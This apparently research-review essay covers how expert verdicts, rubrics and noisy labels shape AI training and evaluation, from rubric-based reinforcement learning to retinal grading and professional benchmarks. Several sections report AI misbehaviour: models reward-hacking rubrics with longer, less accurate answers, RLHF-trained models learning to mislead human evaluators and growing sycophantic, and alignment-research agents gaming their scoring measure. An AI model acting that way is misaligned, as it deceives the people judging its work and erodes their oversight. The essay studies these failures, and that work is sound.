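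Eight LLM judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended document in 89.0% of comparisons but got 46.5% of pairs right with the rubric. But always choosing the longer document would have scored 99.3%, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of legal judgment.

### Training on rubric scores

A rubric that misses some differences in quality may still be useful for grading finished work. Using it for training is riskier, because each round makes high-scoring answers more likely, including those that score well for the wrong reasons. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a small Qwen model and automatically generated rubrics for medical and science questions. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to a question, an LLM judge decided which criteria each answer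 met, and training shifted the model towards answers that scored above the group's average.

The judge was part of the problem. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, scores rose steeply, but much of the gain was undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) check the criteria that the model had newly been credited with meeting. On medical questions, all three rejected 39% of this new credit early in training and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to accept an answer that met only one of two requirements in a criterion. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credit stayed between 15% and 21%.

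A better judge could not fix flaws in the rubrics. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without the rubrics.

To measure quality without the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three models rate both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then give each an overall score. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

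| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The researchers attribute the result to rubrics that mostly rewarded adding things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults such as false statements. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became 2.8 times as long.

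Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for containing no false claims. A short answer with five facts and no false claims scores 6 out of 10. A long answer with all nine facts and three false claims scores 9. Training on this rubric favours the long answer, even though a patient might be safer with the short one.

Criteria that would prevent this are difficult to write, because a rubric can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way the answer could mislead. Having experts write the rubrics may not solve the problem. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, 76.1% of the weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something.

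No expert rated the overall quality of the answers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Models rated it without the rubrics, under instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. The ratings were therefore not pure overall verdicts, and the instructions favoured the original model's shorter answers. Still, incorrect claims, which were counted separately, rose during training, so the wording of the instructions does not fully explain the loss of quality. The researchers ran each training set-up only once, and they acknowledge that the link between presence criteria and worse answers is a correlation.

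### What rubrics do well

Mahmoud and colleagues could find the imbalance because someone had written the criteria down. A reward model trained on verdicts may favour additions just as strongly, but it has no list of criteria for anyone to classify. Unlike a preference comparison, rubric scores also show a developer which criteria an answer failed.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Yang and colleagues cite, Gunjal and colleagues found that models trained on rubric scores did better in medicine and science than models trained on an LLM judge's overall ratings. This does not show that rubrics are better than experts' verdicts. Yang and colleagues did not train any models, so their results cannot show whether the lawyers' choices would have been a better training signal than their rubric scores.

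The quality of the rubric matters a lot. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two small LLM judges pick the better answer in each of 300 pairs from a benchmark where the worse answer has the more attractive style. The judges used no rubric, a randomly chosen one, one that GPT-5 had rated good, or one that it had rated bad.

| Rubric | Accuracy of Tulu 3 | Accuracy of Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
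| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

So using a bad rubric was worse than using none. Some of the gain from good rubrics reflects how they were identified, because GPT-5 rated each rubric partly on how well it distinguished the better answer from the worse one. Developers can sort rubrics this way only for pairs where they already know which answer is better.

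Kawabata and Sugawara use such pairs for training. A model writes 16 rubrics for each pair, and the researchers measure whether each rubric moves a judge towards the preferred answer or away from it. They then train one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognise misleading ones and judge without them. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 58.3% for Tulu 3 and 78.5% for Qwen3, compared with 55.0% and 74.7% for judges trained on the same preferences without rubrics.

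### Deriving a rubric from a pair of outputs

Other researchers look for the criteria in the differences between outputs. In an example from *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a "Total" column in the Q3 sheet of a workbook and wants the other sheets left alone. One attempt puts a formula in each row that adds up the monthly figures. Another pastes in the same totals as fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as a monthly figure changes.

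Suppose an accountant prefers the attempt with formulas but gives no reason. The method in *CDRRM*, by Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), would turn that verdict into a rubric as follows:

1. An LLM chooses the qualities that matter for this request from a longer list, for example accuracy and usefulness.
2. It assesses each attempt on those qualities, and has to quote the part of the request and the part of the attempt that each assessment rests on. Here it would quote a formula from one attempt and a fixed number from the other.
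3. An LLM compares the two assessments and writes a short rubric that explains the accountant's choice, such as "The totals update when a monthly figure changes".
4. An LLM judges the pair again using only this rubric. The researchers keep the rubric if the LLM chooses the same attempt as the accountant, and otherwise discard it.

Liu and colleagues used rubrics from about 3,000 pairs to train a model to write rubrics for new pairs. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model that judged with these rubrics averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 85.2% for the best competing model they list.

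The check in step 4 is easy to pass because the rubric only has to reproduce the verdict on the pair it came from. If the attempt with formulas also happened to have a wider column, the criterion "The column is wide enough to read" would pass, even if the accountant never noticed the width. The rubric can therefore overfit in the same way as criteria that people write after seeing a few outputs.

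RubricCraft does not need the accountant's verdict. It starts from a rubric and improves it by comparing attempts:

1. The starting rubric requires a "Total" column, correct totals and no changes to other sheets.
2. An LLM grades both attempts. Both meet all three criteria, so they tie.
3. Another LLM compares the attempts and notices that they differ in a way no criterion covers.
4. A third LLM adds a criterion that requires formulas, and the first grades the same attempts again.

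Comparing attempts can also expose vague criteria. If a third attempt restyles a heading on another sheet, it becomes clear that the rubric doesn't specify whether this counts as a change. But without a verdict, an LLM has to work out from the request alone that formulas are better than fixed numbers. That is easy here, but it would be much harder to work out which of two replies to someone in despair is better.

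Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their RubricCraft rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks. These rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that the same model wrote from only the task and the original workbook. Comparing attempts probably explains little of this difference, because the model had also seen how the correct workbook differed from the original when it wrote the RubricCraft rubrics, and most of those rubrics passed the checks without repair.

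Comparing attempts by three different models prompted repairs to other rubrics. AI reviewers judged 19 of these repairs, rating 11 as improvements, four as neutral and four as harmful. Some of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made, which comparing their attempts could not reveal.

None of these three methods has been tested against the judgment of the experts a developer would want to capture. C2 and CDRRM succeeded at predicting preferences recorded in benchmarks, and RubricCraft succeeded at agreeing with a program that compares cells with a reference workbook. The reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks that the AI reviewers examined. A direct test would give the accountant new pairs in which one attempt uses formulas and the other doesn't but is better in some other way. If she often chose the attempt without formulas, the derived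 criterion would leave out at least part of what she bases her judgment on.

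## Training models on wrong or inconsistent verdicts

In theory, a model can learn to ignore random errors in experts' verdicts but not errors that follow a pattern it can recognise. Researchers have tested this by training models on verdicts with known errors, some introduced deliberately.

### Random labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on about 8,700 preference comparisons. Annotators had rated how much better one answer was on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for a tie. The researchers replaced a share of these ratings with random values from the scale, then tested the resulting reward model on two benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

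| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Guessing would score about 0.5, so the model still learned a good deal when three-quarters of the labels were random. This is less surprising given that a random label often favours the better answer by chance. Three of the seven steps favour the better answer, three favour the worse one and one is a tie. With 75% of labels replaced at random, about 57% still favour the better answer and 32% favour the worse one.

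Individual scores evidently vary a lot between training runs for reasons unrelated to the amount of noise. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the model scored higher with three-quarters of the labels replaced (0.724) than with half replaced (0.619).

In a second test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down the scale. Accuracy on RewardBench was 0.846 even when they moved every label, and they conclude that their method absorbs systematic bias. But they chose the direction at random for each label, so the shifts tended to cancel out. A one-step shift also cannot reverse a preference, though it can turn a slight one into a tie. The experiment did not test a shared bias, which would move labels the same way on the same kind of pair, for example one step towards the longer answer.

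### Wrong answer keys

Some developers train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model writes several answers to a problem and a program rewards those that match a reference answer. Several studies had reported that this works almost as well when the reference answers are wrong. In one of them, a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of a model trained on correct ones when tested on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

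Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute this. They studied four kinds of noise:

- wrong reference answers that a language model had written
- random whole numbers used as reference answers
- a reward for any answer in the right format, whatever its content
- real mistakes that people had made when writing database queries

Zhu and Kang first checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers from the earlier study and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer in a different format. They then used GPT-5 Pro to find the valid answers to each problem and removed 16.4% of the data. A model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8.5–10% lower on three sets of mathematics problems than one trained on correct answers,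 and no better than one rewarded only for the right format. A model trained on random numbers did even worse, ending up less accurate than before training.

The correct answers hidden in the earlier data may not explain the whole difference. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the loss grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all were. If it grows fairly evenly in between, having 16% correct answers would reduce the loss by less than two percentage points, but the two studies' results on MATH-500 differ by about four.

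Another earlier study found that a model kept improving when up to 40% of its rewards were flipped at random. Zhu and Kang object that random flips can cancel out over repeated attempts at a problem, whereas a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time. The wrong answers in their data also came from the model they were training, so training rewarded mistakes it was already likely to make. The model received 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones.

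For the test with real mistakes, Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a public dataset of questions and database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

Two studies of noisy training data measured losses of similar size, although Zhu and Kang call noise "destructive" and Afsharrad and colleagues describe a "graceful" decline. With half the labels random, the reward model that Afsharrad and colleagues tested lost about nine percentage points of accuracy on RewardBench. With half the reference answers wrong, the five improved training algorithms that Zhu and Kang tested ended up 3.1–7.3% below ordinary training on correct answers. The tasks are too different for a close comparison.

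### Strong models with weak teachers

Training on another model's mistakes is also a way to study how people might supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human expert:

1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new cases.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on those partly wrong labels.
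3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

The *performance gap recovered* is the student's gain in accuracy over the small model, as a fraction of the gain made by the copy trained on correct labels. If the small model is right 60% of the time, the copy 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always did better than their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes more than 40% from teachers closer to their own size. Students did worst at predicting which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, the task most like learning from expert verdicts. They usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there.

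#### Errors that are easy to imitate

The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. On the preference task, students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse, well before they had seen all the training data once.

Burns and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on how easily a student could predict the mistakes in its labels. To test this, they compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. A student designed to be able to reproduce the teacher's labels exactly hardly improved on the teacher. When they instead flipped the same share of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

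The most extreme test added the teacher's answer to every question, so the student only had to repeat it. Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the teachers. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, which would make human mistakes easy to copy.

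#### Newer results

Later work has confirmed that weak supervision can fail. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), student models did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained on a weak teacher's biased labels does not converge on the right answers.

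Other results are much better than those of 2023. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of a weak teacher's labels was correct, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be correct. Their largest student model, trained on those labels, scored 87.1% on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, compared with 87.0% when trained on correct labels and 86.0% when trained on a random selection of the teacher's labels. The teacher scored 52.6%.

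But this student already scored 79.4% before any training, which recovered 78% of the gap by Burns and colleagues' measure. Training on the randomly selected labels raised that to 97%. Most of the success on these questions therefore came from what the student already knew. Filtering made more difference in competition mathematics, where the teacher solved only 4% of the problems. One student improved from 10.9% to 19.6% with randomly selected labels, 22.0% with filtered labels and 22.9% with correct labels.

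AI agents have also searched for better methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two of the company's researchers spent a week refining earlier methods on small models and recovered 23% of the gap. Claude agents took five more days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic reports that the agents gamed the measure in ways it had not anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says that the results vanished in production. The agents could also submit their work to a server that scored it using correct answers. A developer who has only expert verdicts would have no such score to guide the search.

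### Training on approval

A weak teacher labels a fixed set of cases, so its mistakes are made before the student starts training. But a model trained to win approval produces new outputs as it learns, and some may win approval because they are harder to judge.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models of the time. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after the approval training. Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

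Two versions of the question-answering model learned from different reward models, one trained on general comparisons of chatbots and the other on people's judgments of the same kind of answer.

| | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, general comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
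| Answers, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The outputs became hardly any more accurate. The evaluators chose between two answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so they weren't making less effort. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The cause therefore seems to be the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

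Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' judgments at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. A model can therefore learn to produce outputs that people misjudge even when its reward matches human judgments nearly as well as another person's judgments would.

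The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study were not specialists and had little time. Experts with an hour for each output might do much better, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill. Their result is most relevant to large labelling projects, where annotators often work quickly.

Later studies support this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that the share of a model's responses receiving the top rating rose markedly after RLHF, to more than 80%, but that all four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common on one benchmark. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can lead a reward model to favour uncritical agreement with the user, and when training then makes a chatbot more agreeable.

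### Remedies and their assumptions

#### Filtering and corrected penalties

The simplest remedy is to remove labels that look wrong. Some methods remove the labels that are hardest for a model to learn, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder to predict than correct ones. This works for careless slips but not for mistakes that experts make every time, because those are easy to predict.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this assumption by training their filter on cases with known answers. The filter still worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also uses the teacher's internal activations, which a developer cannot get from a human expert. A filter for experts' verdicts would need other clues, such as how confident the expert was or whether they gave the same verdict when asked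 twice.

Other methods keep every label but change the training penalty so that wrong labels do less damage. One adjusts the penalty or reward using estimated error rates. Zhu and Kang tested such a method using the true share of wrong reference answers in their data, and it still did not compensate for the errors. The method wrongly assumes that errors do not depend on the problem.

Burns and colleagues used a different penalty, which reinforces the student's confident predictions even when they contradict the label. For the largest student with the smallest teacher, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method assumes that the student's confident predictions are already more accurate than the teacher's labels. When the question included the teacher's answer, the same penalty recovered only about 5% of the gap.

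#### Errors that depend on the case

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, designed a method for errors that are more common on some cases than on others. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that finds the cheapest way to match one collection of items with another. Here it matches the recorded labels with the reward model's own predictions:

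1. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar lists.
2. The method calculates the cost of matching each label with each prediction. The cost is high if the answers they belong to are very different, or if the label and the prediction disagree.
3. It finds the cheapest set of matches that uses only part of the labels, for example 80% if the developer expects 20% to be wrong. It ignores the rest.
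4. It trains the reward model on the matches and repeats the process.

Suppose experts labelled nine of ten very similar answers good and one bad, and the reward model predicts that all ten are good. The "bad" label is hard to fit because it conflicts with the predictions for all the similar answers, so the method leaves it out. But if the experts who labelled the other nine shared a blind spot, the method would discard the only correct verdict.

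Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets after flipping some of the labels. On one of them, its average squared error was 0.063, well below the 0.083 for ordinary training but only slightly below the 0.066 for the best of 15 other methods. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when wrong labels follow patterns that look like those of correct ones.

#### Weighting the experts

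Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a developer can be wrong to give more weight to the more accurate experts, because a model does not inherit all of its teachers' errors.

Suppose one radiologist's errors come from misleading referral letters that the model never sees. A second radiologist's errors are smaller, but they come from an image feature that the model can learn. If the two radiologists' average squared errors are 4 and 1 and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination of their scores weights the first at 20% and the second at 80%. With enough data, a model trained on that combination inherits an average squared error of 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. A model trained only on the less accurate radiologist's scores would inherit no error.

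A developer may be unable to work out from the verdicts alone how much weight to give each expert, because disagreement between experts cannot reveal an error they all share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the labels from a pair of teachers are the same, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. A developer needs correct labels to tell the two situations apart. The number of correct labels needed does not depend on the size of the model. It depends on how many differences between the teachers remain unresolved, which is always fewer than the number of teachers. However, the proofs cover only models whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model.

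#### If every expert makes the same mistake

| Remedy | What it assumes | Does it help with a shared error? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing labels that are hard to learn | Wrong labels are harder to predict | No, and it may remove the few correct labels |
| A filter trained on known answers | The known cases contain the same kinds of error | Yes, if that assumption holds |
| Correcting for error rates | The rates are known and do not depend on the case | No |
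| Encouraging the model to trust itself | The model already knows better | Sometimes, but less if the error is easy to copy |
| Optimal transport | Most labels on similar cases are correct | No, and it may remove the few correct labels |
| Weighting the experts | The experts make different errors | No, because every weighted average contains the shared error |

Both remedies that can help draw on information from outside the verdicts, either known answers or what the model learned earlier. Relying on the model's earlier knowledge is riskier, because when a confident model contradicts every expert, a developer without known answers cannot tell whether the model or the experts are wrong.

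### Simulated noise and real disagreement

Most of these experiments used artificial noise that bears little resemblance to disagreement between experts. For example, one of the psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies gave nearly all of them the same low score for boundaries. A model could easily learn that habit, but replacing labels at random doesn't produce such a consistent pattern.

The choice of data can also leave out real disagreement. Pan and colleagues used software to flag suspicious labels in five public preference datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of labels in three of them, and 39% and 48% in the other two. They ran their experiments on the three cleanest datasets because they needed trustworthy labels to test against. This was reasonable, but it left the method untested where people's preferences were hardest to predict. Some flagged labels may also reflect a minority's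 considered view, which a method that removes unusual labels would lose.

Zhu and Kang's database queries contain real human mistakes, but these have definite corrections. One author corrected each query and another checked it, and they disagreed only twice over 600 queries. Nobody could correct the psychiatrists' scores in this way. The study measures the harm from mistakes that people recognise once someone points them out. It doesn't show how experts who would each defend their verdict would affect a model.

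Burns and colleagues found that predictable errors in labels did more harm than random ones at the same accuracy, so tests that flip labels at random probably understate the harm from experts' errors. Researchers could measure the difference with biopsies for which later events confirmed the correct diagnosis. They would train one model on pathologists' actual verdicts and another on the correct diagnoses with random errors added at the same rate. If the first model were less accurate, the cause would be the pattern of the pathologists' errors, since both sets of labels would be equally accurate.

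## Medical AI and professional benchmarks built on expert verdicts

Eye doctors who check photographs of the retina for diabetic damage sometimes overlook microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that may be the only sign of early disease, and mistake dust on the camera lens for damage. Flipping labels at random does not imitate these errors. Researchers at Google tried to remove such errors from the labels used to build a screening system.

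### Retinal specialists who settled their disagreements

In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists independently graded 1,813 images on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus. The consensus grade was higher than the majority vote of their original grades for 97 images and lower for 16.

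The consensus was that 210 images showed at least moderate disease, the level that calls for a referral. By majority vote, the specialists had missed 25 of them (11.9%) and graded 22 of those 25 as free of disease. Each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%.

Much of this gain might have come from extra votes instead of discussion. If the three specialists' misses were independent, a majority vote would catch about 87% of the diseased images, and the actual vote caught 88.1%. Under the same assumption, a vote of nine such specialists would catch about 97%. But the consensus misses any lesion that all three overlooked even during discussion, so the specialists' errors may overlap more than these figures suggest. The consensus was also based only on the photographs, not on a later examination of the patients.

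Discussion also brought unstated rules into the open, which voting cannot do. Some of the specialists had been checking a wider area than the standard protocol specifies when they looked for signs of swelling in the centre of the retina. The three also found that the official definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear, and many of their disagreements disappeared once they had agreed on more precise definitions. The unstated rules were relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since the specialists could state them as soon as a colleague's different grade gave them a reason to.

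The effect on the AI model is harder to isolate. Krause and colleagues trained it on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, given without discussion. They used consensus grades for only 3,737 other images, to choose settings such as image resolution. The table shows the AUC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| | Tested against the majority vote | Tested against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
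| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The final model also had more training data and a newer design, and the researchers did not build a version tuned on majority votes for comparison. The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 therefore does not show how much discussion helped.

Better verdicts on a few thousand images helped most clearly by revealing an improvement that the majority vote had partly hidden. When the researchers tested detection of even mild disease against that vote, sharper images seemed to improve performance by only about 1%. Against the consensus, sharper images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less in the original low-resolution images, so sharper ones should help a model find it. But if most of the specialists missed it, a model that finds it is marked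 wrong.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

A hospital might build a model from the labels of whichever doctor is available, rather than from a single answer that doctors reach through discussion. Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, tested how much the choice of doctor mattered. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each labelled the same 60 snapshots of patients from A (relatively stable) to E (severe instability of the heart and circulation). Each snapshot contained six measurements, including heart rate, blood pressure and doses of two drugs. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's labels and applied all 11 models to 2,600 cases from another dataset.

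The models agreed poorly, with kappa averaging 0.255 across pairs and ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. One consultant's model was the least likely to give the label that stood for discharge, while two others gave it correctly most often. A hospital that used one consultant's labels would therefore adopt that consultant's threshold for calling a patient stable.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the small training set. One consultant rated only one snapshot E (1.7%), so that consultant's model was trained on a single example of a patient in extreme danger.

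Sylolypavan and colleagues also checked the models against patient outcomes. Half of the new cases came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. They counted a model as right if it gave A to the survivors and E to those who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants was right about 25% of the time. When the vote included only the consultants whose labels a model could most easily reproduce, the figure rose to 44%. The researchers recommend checking this "learnability" before taking a vote.

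The recommendation needs better evidence, because a rule that gave every patient an A would have been right 50% of the time. The consultants had judged how ill a patient was at one moment, and a patient can be well enough to leave without being rated A. The test therefore favored consultants who used the extreme letters freely. The two consultants whose models most often gave A correctly were among the three with the most learnable labels.

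A second test supports this reading. The researchers averaged each model's labels over a patient's last five hours and accepted milder letters as correct. All the models improved, and leaving out the less learnable consultants made only a small difference. Across consultants, the correlation between learnability and accuracy was 0.51 in the original test and −0.51 in this one. Checking against an outcome can mislead when the experts were judging something else.

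### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Radiologists grade X-rays of arthritic knees by the visible damage, but the grades explain patients' pain poorly. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network in 2021 to predict the pain score that patients had reported for each knee. They trained it on 25,049 observations from 2,877 people and validated it on 11,320 observations from another 1,295 people.

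The network predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures, according to *Assessing Pain Research*. It also accounted for about five times as much of the racial disparity in pain, the difference in average pain between racial groups whose knees a given measure rates as equally damaged. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* notes that Pierson and colleagues built the model specifically to remedy a health disparity. The X-rays evidently contained information about pain that the radiologists' grades left out. But a model might also reduce the unexplained disparity by recognising a patient's race from the image, so the size of the reduction alone does not prove that the new information concerns the knee.

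More careful grading could not have produced this result. Krause and colleagues improved the answers to an existing question, how severe the disease in an image is, while Pierson and colleagues changed the question to how much the knee hurts. Even if the radiologists had settled every disagreement, their consensus would still have described damage on the standard scale, and training on it would not have led a model to learn about painful features outside that scale.

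Choosing the patient's report does not make the radiologist wrong, because a surgeon planning an operation may need to know about visible damage that does not hurt yet. Pain reports have errors too, and two people with the same knee damage may use the scale differently. The network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, so its training used the experts' judgments without treating them as the final answer.

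| | What the model learned to predict | What the researchers tested it against |
|---|---|---|
| Krause and colleagues | Doctors' grades | Specialists' consensus |
| Sylolypavan and colleagues | One consultant's labels, or a vote | Whether the patient left alive or died |
| Pierson and colleagues | Pain reported by the patient | Pain reported by other patients |

A newer example suggests that a model can come closer to the truth than its labels even without a new target. *Event-Level Identification of Sleep Apnea Using FMCW Radar* reports that a model trained on physicians' labels of interrupted breathing was sometimes closer to the true values than those labels were. The physicians had apparently labelled some normal breathing as abnormal during periods with many interruptions. Being closer in some cases does not establish that the model was more accurate overall.

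### Professionals who compare finished work

Office work seldom has an outcome as clear as pain or survival, so OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has professionals compare an AI's finished work with a person's and choose the better one. The tasks are representative of work in 44 occupations and were designed by people with an average of 14 years' experience. The researchers published 220 of the tasks and an automated grader.

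Human graders on one benchmark agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, according to notes on an episode of the podcast Justified Posteriors. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of anonymous notes that appears to describe the same benchmark, puts agreement at 71% between experts and 66% between the automated grader and experts. It concludes that the automated grader is almost as good as another expert.

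The gap between the grader and the experts may be wider than five points. If one of two pieces of work is always better and graders make independent mistakes, two experts who agree 71% of the time are each right about 82% of the time, and a grader that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time. According to the notes, the grader, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-5, matched experts less well on the work of capable OpenAI models. Agreement was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. If that is why agreement was higher, the verdicts become less reliable as models approach the human standard, which is when developers most need them.

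A simple comparison also doesn't show how badly the loser did. According to the podcast notes, 2.7% of the AI's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A tally of wins and losses counts a loss from such an error the same as a loss from a slightly awkward paragraph.

In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, an LLM judge instead checks answers against physicians' rubrics. Whether another physician would have written the same criteria is a separate question from whether the judge applies them as a physician would. Even a judge that applied them perfectly would reproduce any flaw in the rubric, such as the heavy weighting towards what an answer includes, which Mahmoud and colleagues found.

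RAND, a research organisation, found that a model using a single rubric sometimes matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria gave consistently worse results. But matching nonexperts does not show that a model can replace physicians.

#### Where the scores stand

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached parity with professionals on GDPval by February 2026. It also reports that AI's economic effects remained muted, and attributes this to benchmarks favouring clean, self-contained tasks.

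AI performs very differently on the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects that includes architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. Claude Fable 5 had raised the top score to 16.1% by July 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Both benchmarks compare AI with professionals, so a claim that AI is "as good as a professional" means little without a description of the tasks.

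Model rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on it in late November 2026, but researchers at Epoch AI had just found that Astra did much worse than Claude Fable 5.2 on their own work.

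### Staff who judge models as colleagues

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI, gave AI systems three of his own tasks and judged the results by whether he would use them. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data he supplied. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The model fixed some of the problems, but new ones appeared, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the article from scratch.

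Ho gave the model a list of forty faults, but it still did not produce an article he wanted to publish. Part of his standard may have been tacit, or the model may just have been bad at revising. Giving the same list to a human writer would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

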